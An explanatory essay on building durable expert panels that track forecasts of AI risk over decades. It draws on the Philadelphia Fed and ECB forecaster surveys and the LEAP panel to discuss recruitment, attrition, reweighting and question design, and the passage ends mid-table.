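# Designing durable expert panels for tracking AI risk expectations over decades

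## Expert panels and what makes them hard to sustain

A standing expert panel is a group of people who answer questions repeatedly, so that researchers can compare each person's answers over time. Each round of questions is called a wave. Central banks have used such panels for decades to learn what professional economists expect of inflation, growth and unemployment. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began a similar panel on artificial intelligence, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Some of its questions concern the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. To find out whether experts are growing more worried about AI, researchers have to ask comparable people comparable questions over a long period. Economists have done this since 1968, though their oldest quarterly panel nearly ended after two decades.

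### One round of the US survey

That panel is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters (US SPF), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019) describes its timetable. Each quarter, the bank's staff send out the questionnaire as soon as the government publishes its first estimate of the previous quarter's gross domestic product (GDP). Forecasters have just over a week to reply, and the results come out about two weeks after the GDP release. The short window keeps the answers comparable, because anyone who replied two weeks later would know more.

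The members forecast the economy as part of their jobs. Croushore (1993), in *Introducing*, counted 36 participants in one round: 13 from Wall Street firms, eight from banks, five from consultancies, three from university research centres and seven from other companies. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) had 32 participants. They forecast growth, unemployment, inflation and other variables for the current quarter, the next four quarters and several calendar years. They also put probabilities on ranges of outcomes and on a fall in GDP. Every third quarter, the staff also ask about the "natural" rate of unemployment, the rate at which the economy is in equilibrium. Of the 24 who answered that question in 2026, half said they use the concept.

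Some of the answers, beside those from three months earlier:

| Question | Previous round | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026, annual rate (median) | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment in the third quarter of 2026 (median) | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Chance that GDP falls in the third quarter of 2026 (mean) | 25.1% | 13.3% |
| Average consumer price inflation, 2026–2035 (median) | 2.40% | 2.30% |

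Besides these summaries, the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page offers every individual answer, with an identification number in place of a name, so researchers can follow one forecaster through the years without learning who it is. Croushore explains that anonymity lets economists contradict their employers' official positions, but concedes that it also means nobody has to answer for a bad forecast. The same page links to 62 pages of documentation and a 46-page list of corrections to the historical data, which gives some idea of the upkeep.

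### Three terms

A point forecast is a prediction of a single outcome. In Croushore's example, someone predicts in November 1991 that consumer prices will rise 4.0% in 1992. Prices rise 2.9%, so the forecast error (the actual value minus the forecast) is −1.1 percentage points.

A density forecast spreads probability over all possible outcomes, usually by dividing them into ranges, or bins. Croushore imagines a forecaster who expects GDP to grow 3.5% and who gives these probabilities:

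| Growth in GDP | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1.0–1.9% | 5% |
| 2.0–2.9% | 20% |
| 3.0–3.9% | 50% |
| 4.0–4.9% | 20% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 5% |

A colleague who put 95% on the middle bin could give the same point forecast of 3.5%, and only their density forecasts would differ. The spread within one person's density forecast shows how uncertain that person is. Disagreement, the spread between different people's forecasts, is a poor measure of uncertainty. Croushore cites research by Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros in which disagreement understated it.

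Resolution means deciding what happened under rules that the organisers write in advance, called the resolution criteria. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, just after that survey wave closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order did not count because both models had already been released.

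### How the economic panels lasted

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the US survey in the fourth quarter of 1968. Zarnowitz, an economist at the University of Chicago, promoted it in news releases and studied its accuracy. More than 50 forecasters took part each quarter in the first years, but Croushore reports that fewer than 20 did by 1988. The sponsors lost interest, Zarnowitz retired from academia, and the survey stopped after the first quarter of 1990.

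Its rescue owed a good deal to luck. Croushore, then an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, had just used the data in a research project and offered to take the survey over. With a colleague, Leonard Mills, he invited new forecasters, which brought the number of participants back into the 30s, and moved the deadline forward. They also filled in the missing wave by asking forecasters for printed copies of the forecasts they had made in the second quarter of 1990, as Croushore and Stark recount. The Philadelphia Fed's *Acknowledgments* page credits Zarnowitz, a retired professor, with encouraging the bank to step in and with supplying many of the old records. The survival of a series of more than twenty years thus depended on one enthusiastic user and one retired professor's files. Recovering the missing wave was possible because professional forecasters write down dated forecasts whether or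 not anyone surveys them. Few experts on AI risk do, so an AI panel probably couldn't recover a wave it missed.

Other central banks followed. The Bank of England has surveyed outside forecasters since 1996, and the European Central Bank (ECB) began its own Survey of Professional Forecasters (ECB SPF) in the first quarter of 1999, just after the launch of the euro. *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF* (Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues) reports an average of 58 replies per round from an active panel averaging 75, where active members are those who have replied at least once in the past eight rounds. Nobody has answered every round, and only 16 respondents have answered more than 90% of them. The paper estimates that without new members, the active panel would have shrunk to around 50 and the replies to around 40, so even a stable panel is only partly the same group of people.

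### Surveys of AI experts

People have surveyed AI researchers for about as long, but in scattered, one-off polls. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects the early ones. In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists and asked, among other things, about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

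In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, and respondents on average gave an 18% chance that its long-run effect would be extremely bad (an existential catastrophe). Müller and Bostrom borrowed wording from earlier polls so that results could be compared, and suggested repeating their questionnaire later.

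The research project AI Impacts came closer to a series, with surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The best-known result is that the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047 in the 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). It is hard to say how much of this very large one-year shift came from researchers changing their minds, because each survey drew mostly on a fresh sample.

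A panel shows who changed their answers and by how much, while a fresh sample can show only that the average changed. A fresh sample does include people who have just joined the field, and nobody has to retain the old respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found only two earlier AI surveys that had matched some of their respondents to answers from the 2016 survey, and it describes its own panel, LEAP, as the first continuous panel of AI experts. LEAP began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer monthly surveys. The organisers plan to run these for at least three years and to repeat old questions from the second year on.

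The first repetition came in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when panelists again placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 matched panelists, the experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among all participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Two fresh samples would have shown the rise in the averages but not that some people had lowered their answers.

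### Four hazards

A comparison between an old answer and a new one can be unreliable if the question changes, the panel members change, the answer format affects the answer, or the parties dispute the outcome.

Question drift is a change in what a question measures, whether or not its wording changes. The US SPF's main measure of output was gross national product until 1992, when the staff replaced it with GDP. The problem is worse in the AI surveys, which use "high-level machine intelligence" to mean different things. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues note that in the AI Impacts surveys it means machines that outperform humans at every task. The 2040 date from the first survey and the 2047 date from the second therefore refer to different events, so the difference between them doesn't show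 that experts became more cautious.

When people join a panel, leave it or skip waves, the average can move even if nobody changes their mind, which is called a composition effect. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 24% among 72 participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among 29 of the most-cited authors in the field. Suppose half of the conference group had skipped a hypothetical second wave, those who stayed had the same average as those who left, and nobody changed an answer. The average across both groups would have fallen from 19.4% to 16.9%, and a newspaper could have reported that experts were becoming less worried.

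The answer format affects the results more than it seems to. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". A few very late dates raised the mean year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence to 2081, while the median was 2040. Neither figure includes the "never" answers, which 16.5% of respondents gave when asked for the date of a 90% chance.

LEAP's first wave had a subtler problem. Panelists predicted which scenario of AI progress (slow, moderate or rapid) the panel itself would say in 2030 had happened. The outcome of such a panel-resolved question is whatever the panel later says. Murphy and colleagues reported the result as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* post objected that predicting the panel's answers differs from predicting what will happen in the world, and the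 Institute revised both the post and the paper.

Outcomes can be hard to settle even for routine statistics. The US government shutdown left the October 2025 data on consumer prices and unemployment incomplete, so the Philadelphia Fed gave its panelists interpolated values to start from and let them substitute their own, which some did. In its ninth wave, LEAP asked experts how likely it was that an "AI-driven" event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 62%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. After a blackout or a large hack, someone will have to decide how far AI caused it, and the companies involved will have reasons to dispute that decision.

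### Where the comparison with economics strains

Forecasters in the US SPF learn quickly and often how wrong they were, because statisticians measure inflation every month and the survey has now run for more than 230 quarterly rounds. Experts who forecast AI catastrophes, by contrast, may never observe one. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

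Suppose one panelist puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% and another puts it at 3%. This tenfold difference matters a great deal for policy. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 99.7% and the second 97%, so an observer who trusted them equally at first should favour the first by about 51 to 49. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the main weaknesses of AI forecasting in general. For forecasts of catastrophe, waiting for them to resolve will barely help, and it will help only as long as no catastrophe happens.

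AI can also advance while a survey is open. In LEAP's eighth wave, open from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of human work, that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result when the wave opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Panelists who replied in the last three days had access to this result, but those who replied in April did not. The Philadelphia Fed's one-week window is meant to prevent such differences.

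It is also hard to decide who belongs on the panel. Professional economic forecasters are easy to recognise because employers pay for their forecasts, but AI risk is not a settled profession. A computer scientist may know how the models work but little about how governments respond to emergencies, while an economist or policy researcher may have the opposite gap. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, which suggests that the choice matters less than it might seem. However, their result comes from the first three waves, which covered AI progress, science and adoption, and the same groups might not agree about catastrophe.

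## Founding the panel: purpose, host, schedule and members

The founders of a panel first have to decide whose beliefs it will measure, and that choice depends on what the answers are for. Staff can add questions and replace members later, but changing the population is much harder because answers from a new population don't continue the old series.

### Whose beliefs, and for which decisions

Central banks use forecasters' beliefs in two ways. The first is as predictions. ECB staff compare the panel's inflation forecasts with their own, and Allayioti and colleagues found the two about equally accurate. The panel's typical error was 0.99 times the staff's for forecasts one year ahead and 1.08 times for forecasts two years ahead.

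The second use treats the beliefs as facts about the economy that matter even when the beliefs are wrong. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve announced a long-run inflation goal of 2%. Croushore and Stark recount that the Philadelphia Fed soon asked its panelists how their own long-run forecasts compared with the goal. Almost three-quarters saw no meaningful difference, but eight didn't believe the Fed would achieve the goal and forecast higher inflation. Those answers were useful to the Fed whether or not the eight were good forecasters, because they showed how far professionals trusted the announcement.

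Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP's target as the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Asking these experts shows a government what its likely advisers believe, even if some of them forecast badly. A government that wants to know how likely an AI catastrophe is should instead look for the most accurate forecasters, whoever they are. LEAP's organisers also recruited 60 superforecasters, who are chosen for accuracy, and 1,400 members of the public, so that they could compare both groups with the experts.

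Progress in AI forecasting has made this choice more pressing. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with human ones. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best models have probably caught up with superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Alexander lists conditional forecasts (what would follow if some event happened) among the tasks that AI forecasters have not yet been shown to do well.

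A panel whose only purpose was to predict next year's events would struggle to justify its budget against such competition. A panel that measures what experts believe is in a stronger position, because an AI model could guess the experts' answers, but somebody would still have to ask the experts to check the guess. Founders who hope for decades of funding should probably make measuring belief their main purpose and testing accuracy a secondary one.

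The panel's founders also have to choose which kinds of expert to include. For *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked foreign-policy specialists how AI and its governance would look in 2035. Almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep pace. Foreign-policy specialists and computer scientists could both be useful on an AI risk panel, but one group's average answer can't substitute for the other's.

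A panel's purpose can be ambiguous from the start. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that helped pay for LEAP, describes it as a panel that will forecast AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts and other topics. Elsewhere, it says the same grant is for forecasting "the likelihood of potentially harmful AI capabilities and developmental benchmarks". These two purposes would lead to different first questionnaires. LEAP's wave on catastrophic risk was its ninth, almost a year after the launch. That timing suits the first purpose, but under the second, going that long without a baseline on catastrophe would have been a serious loss.

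A written statement of purpose can be short. A hypothetical one might read, "This panel measures what AI researchers, economists and policy specialists believe about the probability of large AI accidents, so that the ministry can decide each year how much to spend on preparing for them." A later director who wanted to drop the accident questions or fill the panel with venture capitalists would have to explain why they were departing from the statement.

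### A host that will still exist

Croushore and Stark's chart of the US survey's managers lists only five people over fifty years. Zarnowitz and Herb Allison ran it at the National Bureau of Economic Research until 1990. Croushore and Mills then restarted it at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Stark joined after Mills left, and has been in charge since Croushore left in 2003. At each handover inside the bank, someone who already knew the survey stayed on. The bank also posts the definition of every variable and a record of every important change, so a new manager doesn't depend on a predecessor's memory.

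A central bank also has the advantage as a host that it needs the results. The ECB runs its survey in early January, April, July and October, between the dates on which the euro area's central banks publish their staff projections. Staff can check the last projections against the panel's answers and use those answers as a starting point for the next projections. The ECB's Governing Council receives the results each quarter for its monetary policy meeting. In the US, Federal Reserve Governor Daniel Tarullo told a Senate subcommittee in 2010 that the Fed had added questions to the US survey to better judge the likelihood of severe economic outcomes. That survey's first sponsors, a statisticians' society and a research institute, did not set monetary policy, which may be why their interest could fade after twenty years without objections from inside either organisation.

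LEAP has less permanent backing. The Forecasting Research Institute planned at least three years of surveys, funded by a two-year, $1,071,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and by a donor, Craig Falls. LEAP offers each expert $2,000 for a full year of surveys, each superforecaster $1,000, and each member of the public $8 per survey. If all 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered twelve surveys, fees would total about $872,000 a year, or $1.74 million over two years. Actual fees are lower because people skip surveys, but the grant alone wouldn't have covered full participation, let alone the salaries of the people who write the questions.

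Over decades the sums grow. Suppose a new panel keeps 300 experts at LEAP's rate for twenty years:

300 × $2,000 × 20 = $12 million

This total excludes staff costs and equals about eleven grants the size of Open Philanthropy's. It also assumes that $2,000 will attract a busy expert in 2045 as well as it does now. If the fee rose by 3% a year, the total would be about $16 million. The economic surveys avoid much of this problem because their members forecast for a living and can submit figures they have already produced.

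An endowment could free the panel from the cycle of short grants. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, $15 million would cover the $600,000 needed each year for fees indefinitely. An endowment of that size is large for a survey but small for a government or a large foundation. The amount needed depends heavily on how often the panel meets. At LEAP's rate of about $167 per survey, four waves a year would cost $4 million over twenty years.

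No existing institution is an obvious host for a panel on AI risk. A central bank is permanent enough, but its work covers AI's effects on jobs and growth, not the probability of mass deaths. A government AI safety institute covers the right subject, though a new administration could close it or change its mission, and some panel members may hesitate to contradict the government that pays them. AI companies have the money and the knowledge, but they also have a direct interest in the answers.

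Dividing the work between two organizations may be the best available solution. A permanent body, such as a national academy, a statistical office or a university, would own the core questions, the records and the list of members. A specialist group would run the survey waves under a contract that comes up for renewal every few years. If the group lost its funding, the series would pause, but the owner could hire another group to continue it. The agreement should also name a successor to the owner and require the group to deposit the complete data after every wave.

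### How often to ask, and how much

The central banks time their surveys around the GDP release in the US and the staff projections in the euro area. AI has no comparable calendar because companies release models when they choose, so LEAP's organisers settled on roughly one wave a month.

| | US SPF | ECB SPF | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | Quarterly | Quarterly | Roughly monthly |
| Timing | After the first GDP estimate | Between staff projections | No outside event |
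| Repeated questions | Most every quarter, some once a year | Every quarter | Once a year |
| Topical questions | Occasional | Frequent | In most waves |

Each LEAP wave has five or six forecasting questions, and the organisers tell experts to expect it to take 30 to 40 minutes. In the first three waves, the median expert took 44 minutes and the median superforecaster took 90. These figures are lower bounds because the survey software stopped timing whenever someone left the page, even to look something up. At 44 minutes each, twelve waves take almost nine hours a year. The fee works out at up to $227 an hour, which is decent pay, but the experts the organisers most want to recruit are shorter of time than of money.

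So far, most of the experts seem to take the work seriously. Murphy and colleagues excluded only two for averaging under 15 minutes per survey and also writing explanations that averaged fewer than ten words. But this effort may not last. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and a few members of the ECB's much less demanding quarterly survey have left because of their workloads.

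The organisers haven't quite kept to a monthly schedule either. The Forecasting Research Institute closed the ninth wave on June 10, 2026, about a year after the launch. An expert who answered all nine would have earned $1,500 of the advertised $2,000.

How often the organisers survey the panel matters less than how they use each survey. They repeat core questions in the same wording on a fixed schedule, which produces the long data series for which the panel exists. Topical questions cover recent events and may never be asked again. The founders need both, but should keep them separate because topical questions always look more urgent than core ones.

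Members of the US survey give their main forecasts every quarter. Once a year they also answer questions on matters that change slowly, such as productivity growth over the next ten years. The staff occasionally ask about current worries, such as house prices, which they first asked about in 2010, after the housing crash. The core list had ten variables in 1968, and the staff added consumer price inflation in 1981 and three more measures of inflation in 2007. They kept the older measures, so the additions didn't interrupt the existing series.

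The ECB's staff also send members a special questionnaire every five years asking how they make their forecasts. In 2023 most members said they derive their probability distributions mainly from judgement, while models play a larger part in their point forecasts. An AI panel could usefully send a similar questionnaire. If experts' estimates of risk doubled over a decade, it would help to know whether their methods had also changed.

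LEAP's organisers distinguish "recurring" questions, which they intend to repeat annually, from "one-shot" questions. Twelve waves of five or six questions allow 60 to 72 questions a year, enough to cover robotics, jobs, security and science as well as catastrophe. This breadth means fewer observations for each recurring question. A question asked once a year produces twenty observations in twenty years, compared with eighty for a quarterly one. A panelist who misses one annual wave goes two years between answers. If opinion jumps between two annual waves, nobody can tell whether a new model, an accident or an election moved it.

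For a panel that has to last, four waves a year would probably be better. In one workable plan, every wave would include four core questions on risk and two topical questions. Once a year, a second set of core questions, on matters that change more slowly, would replace the topical ones. After a major event, the staff could add a short extra wave with only the same core questions and report it separately. Members would spend about three hours a year on the regular waves if they worked at the pace of LEAP's experts.

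The main objection to this plan is that AI often moves too fast for quarterly questions about capabilities. This is less convincing for the probability of a catastrophe by 2050, since one month's news should rarely change a sensible answer by much. Fast-moving questions could also go to AI forecasters. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, shows how this might work. The group put only six forecasting questions to experts in its 29th wave, while AI systems from three companies forecast a longer list, so the experts' time went to the questions on which their opinions mattered most.

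### Defining an expert

Sampling begins with a target population, the people whose beliefs the panel is meant to measure. The organisers then need a sampling frame, a list of people they could invite. Anyone in the population who is not on the list has no chance of joining, and later statistical adjustment cannot change that.

According to Allayioti and colleagues, ECB staff assess candidates for the panel "loosely" on four points: a specific forecasting role in their organisation, expertise in the euro area economy, several years' experience or an international reputation, and autonomy in producing forecasts. Some organisations stopped producing their own forecasts when they joined forecasting networks, and so left the panel. Partly for this reason, the share of members from financial institutions has risen from about 50% to between 60% and 65%.

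AI has few people with the title of forecaster, so LEAP's organisers built lists from scratch for four groups:

- Computer scientists: the 200 most-cited authors in AI, 100 highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers, and the lead authors of top-rated papers at two leading conferences.
- Economists: highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and the members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.
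- Industry: people who contributed to the leading AI models, and technical staff from AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- Policy: five research staff, picked at random, from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes on AI.

The organisers also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI, and they accepted referrals. They asked each participant to name two people likely to agree with them and two likely to disagree. Referrals usually pull a sample towards the friends of those already in it, so asking for people likely to disagree was a sensible precaution. Referrals led to 172 further invitations. A referred person had to meet the standard of another list or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for students and recent graduates), and only seven of those who enrolled did not meet this requirement.

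The ECB's approach leaves more to the judgement of whoever runs the survey, and a future manager might interpret "international renown" differently from the current one. LEAP's rules are easier for an outsider to check, but they depend on particular databases, rankings and magazines. Staff could probably repeat a citation count in 2045, but the chatbot leaderboard used as one source for the industry list may no longer be available. A durable panel could define its groups by what people do, as the ECB does, and use current databases to find them. Whenever a source disappeared, staff would compile the list by both the old and new methods, if they still could, and publish the difference.

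The AI panel's rules should also include the ECB's requirement of autonomy. Five employees of one company may share information, incentives and a public position, so their answers provide less independent evidence than those of five people with different employers. The founders could cap the number of members from any one employer and ask recruits to confirm that they'll give their own opinions. In return, the founders should promise not to attach names to forecasts. Croushore and Stark mention research showing that named forecasters are more inclined to make extreme predictions for publicity.

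### Who accepts the invitation

LEAP's organisers began with a list of 1,773 people and expanded it when too few joined.

| Group | First list | Expanded list | Took part | Share of expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

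The last column and the totals are calculated from Murphy and colleagues' counts. The remaining 59 of LEAP's 339 experts presumably joined through referrals. Overall, about one in fourteen people on the lists took part, and fewer than one in twenty-five of those in industry did.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who join resemble those who don't. Respondents were similar to invitees in some respects. The top-cited computer scientists who took part had an average of 120,000 citations, against 148,000 for those invited, and half of all respondents had more than ten years' experience, against 56% of invitees. Two other differences are more worrying for a panel on AI risk. Only 8% of respondents worked at top AI labs, against 18% of invitees, and 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, against 14% of invitees. Many people in that movement, which tries to do good as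 efficiently as possible, worry about AI catastrophe.

Murphy and colleagues defined affiliation with effective altruism broadly, counting anyone whose employer has had funding from the movement and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risks. Some of the 28% may therefore simply be specialists in the panel's subject who feel no attachment to the movement. It is not surprising that they are keen to take a survey on AI, but it means the people most likely to accept are also likely to differ from the rest on the questions that matter most.

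The shortage of lab employees is a different problem, because they see unreleased models before anyone else. A $2,000 fee probably does little to attract many of them, and confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle. Murphy and colleagues note that several panel members skip questions on which they have inside information. This is proper, but it removes the best-informed answers from the results. Founders might do better to first agree with the companies on which questions employees may answer.

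An invented example shows how much these imbalances could matter. Suppose that members with ties to effective altruism put the probability of some AI disaster at 10% on average, and everyone else puts it at 3%. With affiliated members at 28% of the panel, the average is

0.28 × 10% + 0.72 × 3% = 5.0%

With affiliated members at 14%, as on the invitation list, it is

0.14 × 10% + 0.86 × 3% = 4.0%

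A fifth of the first estimate would be due to who accepted the invitation. The median is less sensitive to this here. If every affiliated member answered exactly 10% and everyone else exactly 3%, the median would be 3% with either share of affiliated members.

### Reweighting, step by step

Pollsters deal with such imbalances by weighting some respondents more than others. LEAP's organisers used the most common method, raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait at a time until the panel resembles the invitation list on every trait. They matched respondents to the first list on years of experience, age, ties to effective altruism, gender, continent, education and work at a top lab.

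This example uses two traits and 100 invented respondents. As in LEAP, 28 have ties to effective altruism and eight work at top labs. The targets are 14% for ties to effective altruism and 18% for work at top labs.

| Respondents | Number | Weight after step 1 | Weight after step 2 | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Ties, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
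| No ties, top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| No ties, elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 1.1 |

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. In step 1, the statistician halves the weight of the 28 people with ties, which brings them to 14% of the total, and raises everyone else's weight by about a fifth. Lab employees now make up 6.8% of the total, far below their 18% target. In step 2, the statistician multiplies their weights by about 2.7 and reduces everyone else's until lab employees reach the target. This raises the share of people with ties back up to 15.9%, so the statistician repeats both steps, making smaller corrections each time, until both shares settle at their targets.

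As the last column shows, weighting gives four lab employees without ties 13% of the panel's weight, so the average can jump if one of them has eccentric opinions or drops out. Weighting makes the panel look more like the list, but it can't add the opinions of the lab employees who didn't join.

In LEAP, raking reduced the share of experts with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12% and raised that of top-lab employees from 8% to 16%. It made little difference to the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues measured each change in standard deviations of the experts' answers and found that the median change was zero in all three waves. The largest change was a fall of 0.38 standard deviations. This is reassuring only for the kind of question they asked. Ties to effective altruism may affect forecasts of catastrophe much more than forecasts of electricity use. Organisers of a risk panel should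 publish the weighted and unweighted results for every core question.

Raking can adjust only for traits recorded for both the respondents and the people on the list. It also assumes that, within each category, people who answered think like those who didn't.

To continue the invented example, suppose that half of the experts without ties are worried and say 5%, and half are unworried and say 1%, for an average of 3%. The two groups don't differ in age, employer or education. If the worried experts are twice as likely to accept the invitation, those who join will average 3.7%. After perfect weighting for ties to effective altruism, the staff will see a panel that matches every target, but its estimate will be 4.6%, while the true average for everyone on the list is still 4.0%.

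The only real remedy is to learn something about the people who decline. The staff could include one core question that takes a minute to answer in the invitation, and ask people to reply even if they don't want to join. They could also offer a higher fee to a random selection of people who ignored the first letter, and check whether those who then join hold different opinions. Both methods cost little at the founding and would be hard to apply years later, once the original invitees have heard the panel's results.

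Even a panel that matched the invitation list perfectly would have the same gaps as the list. The first list was 60% North American, 23% European and 14% Asian, with 3% from everywhere else. The organisers also gave each of the four professional groups a quarter of the total weight, although industry made up 36% of the invitees and policy 16%. Equal weights are a reasonable choice but not a necessary one. Founders should fix the weights in advance, and the panel should keep publishing results with them even if later organisers prefer others, so that readers don't mistake a change in weights for a change in expert opinion.

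### A standing panel or a Delphi study

All this is expensive, and a sponsor may ask whether a single large study would be enough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a good example, conducted in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds and 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from false information to weapons. For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of harm at several levels of severity over the next five years, both if organisations carry on as usual and if they adopt practical safeguards. They also judged who was most vulnerable and who was responsible for acting.

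Where the researchers could track invitations, 20% of those invited responded, and 79% of participants finished all three rounds. The response rate compares well with the 7% of people on LEAP's lists who took part, but the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and agreeing to three rounds is easier than agreeing to years of monthly surveys. Many participants are also listed as co-authors of the report, which academics may value more than a fee. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

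A Delphi study has advantages for deciding which risks deserve attention now. Experts give written reasons, which can reveal when a disagreement comes from reading a definition differently. For example, when Saeri and colleagues asked about harm to AI systems themselves, their severity scale had no category for it. The experts' comments showed that some ratings reflected confusion about the question more than an opinion about the risk.

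The same exchange of views is a drawback in a long series. A member might put a risk at 2%, see that the group's average is 8%, and move to 5%. If the member says 6% five years later, the change could be one point or four, depending on whether the starting point is 5% or 2%. LEAP's organisers had allowed teams and discussion in an earlier forecasting tournament, where debate generally failed to resolve disagreements. In LEAP, members answer alone. They can still read the published results between waves, so their later answers aren't fully independent, but nobody shows them the group's average while they forecast.

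A one-off study is also hard to compare with a panel's series. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a mean probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carried on as usual. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 0.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The first study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, while LEAP defines it as the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. The studies also surveyed different people and summarised their answers differently, so the gap between the two figures is almost no evidence of whether experts' fears are rising or falling.

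A Delphi study could nevertheless be a good way to start a panel. In the year before the first wave, the founders could put a long list of candidate questions through three rounds, drop those that experts read in conflicting ways, and choose the core questions from the rest. They could then invite the participants to join the panel under the same entry rules as everyone else. The first official wave should come several months after the last round. The staff should keep the first-round answers, since those are the only ones the participants gave before seeing their colleagues' views.

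## Separating changes of mind from changes of membership

Some of the panel's first members will soon stop answering, however carefully the founders choose them, and the staff will have to recruit others. Readers must then distinguish shifts in the results caused by changes in membership from real changes of mind.

### How fast panels turn over

In *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, Clements (2021) counted an average of 39.3 respondents per quarter in the US survey between 1991 and 2014. On average, 1.4 people joined and 1.4 left each quarter. About 134 people therefore joined over the 96 surveys, more than three times the number who answered in a typical quarter. About 14% of respondents left each year. If a new AI panel lost members at the same rate, about 66 of 300 founding members would remain after ten years and 15 after twenty.

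The ECB's survey has also depended on recruits, but its core of regular respondents is steadier. Allayioti and colleagues found that around 35 members answered all eight rounds between the spring of 2022 and the start of 2024. If each round drew the usual 58 replies, about two in five replies in each came from members who missed at least one other round. Occasional absences can therefore change the average even in a quarter when nobody joins or leaves the panel.

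LEAP lost more people at the start. After the 23% fall in expert completions between the first two waves, the next fall was only 4%. Perhaps those who found the survey too demanding left at once. The losses also differed between professions, as counts from Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) show:

| Group | Completed any of the first three waves | Completed the second wave | Share | Fall from second to third wave |
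|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 88% | 1.7% |
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 83% | 4.7% |
| Policy specialists | 119 | 97 | 82% | 7.2% |
| Industry staff | 76 | 57 | 75% | 5.3% |

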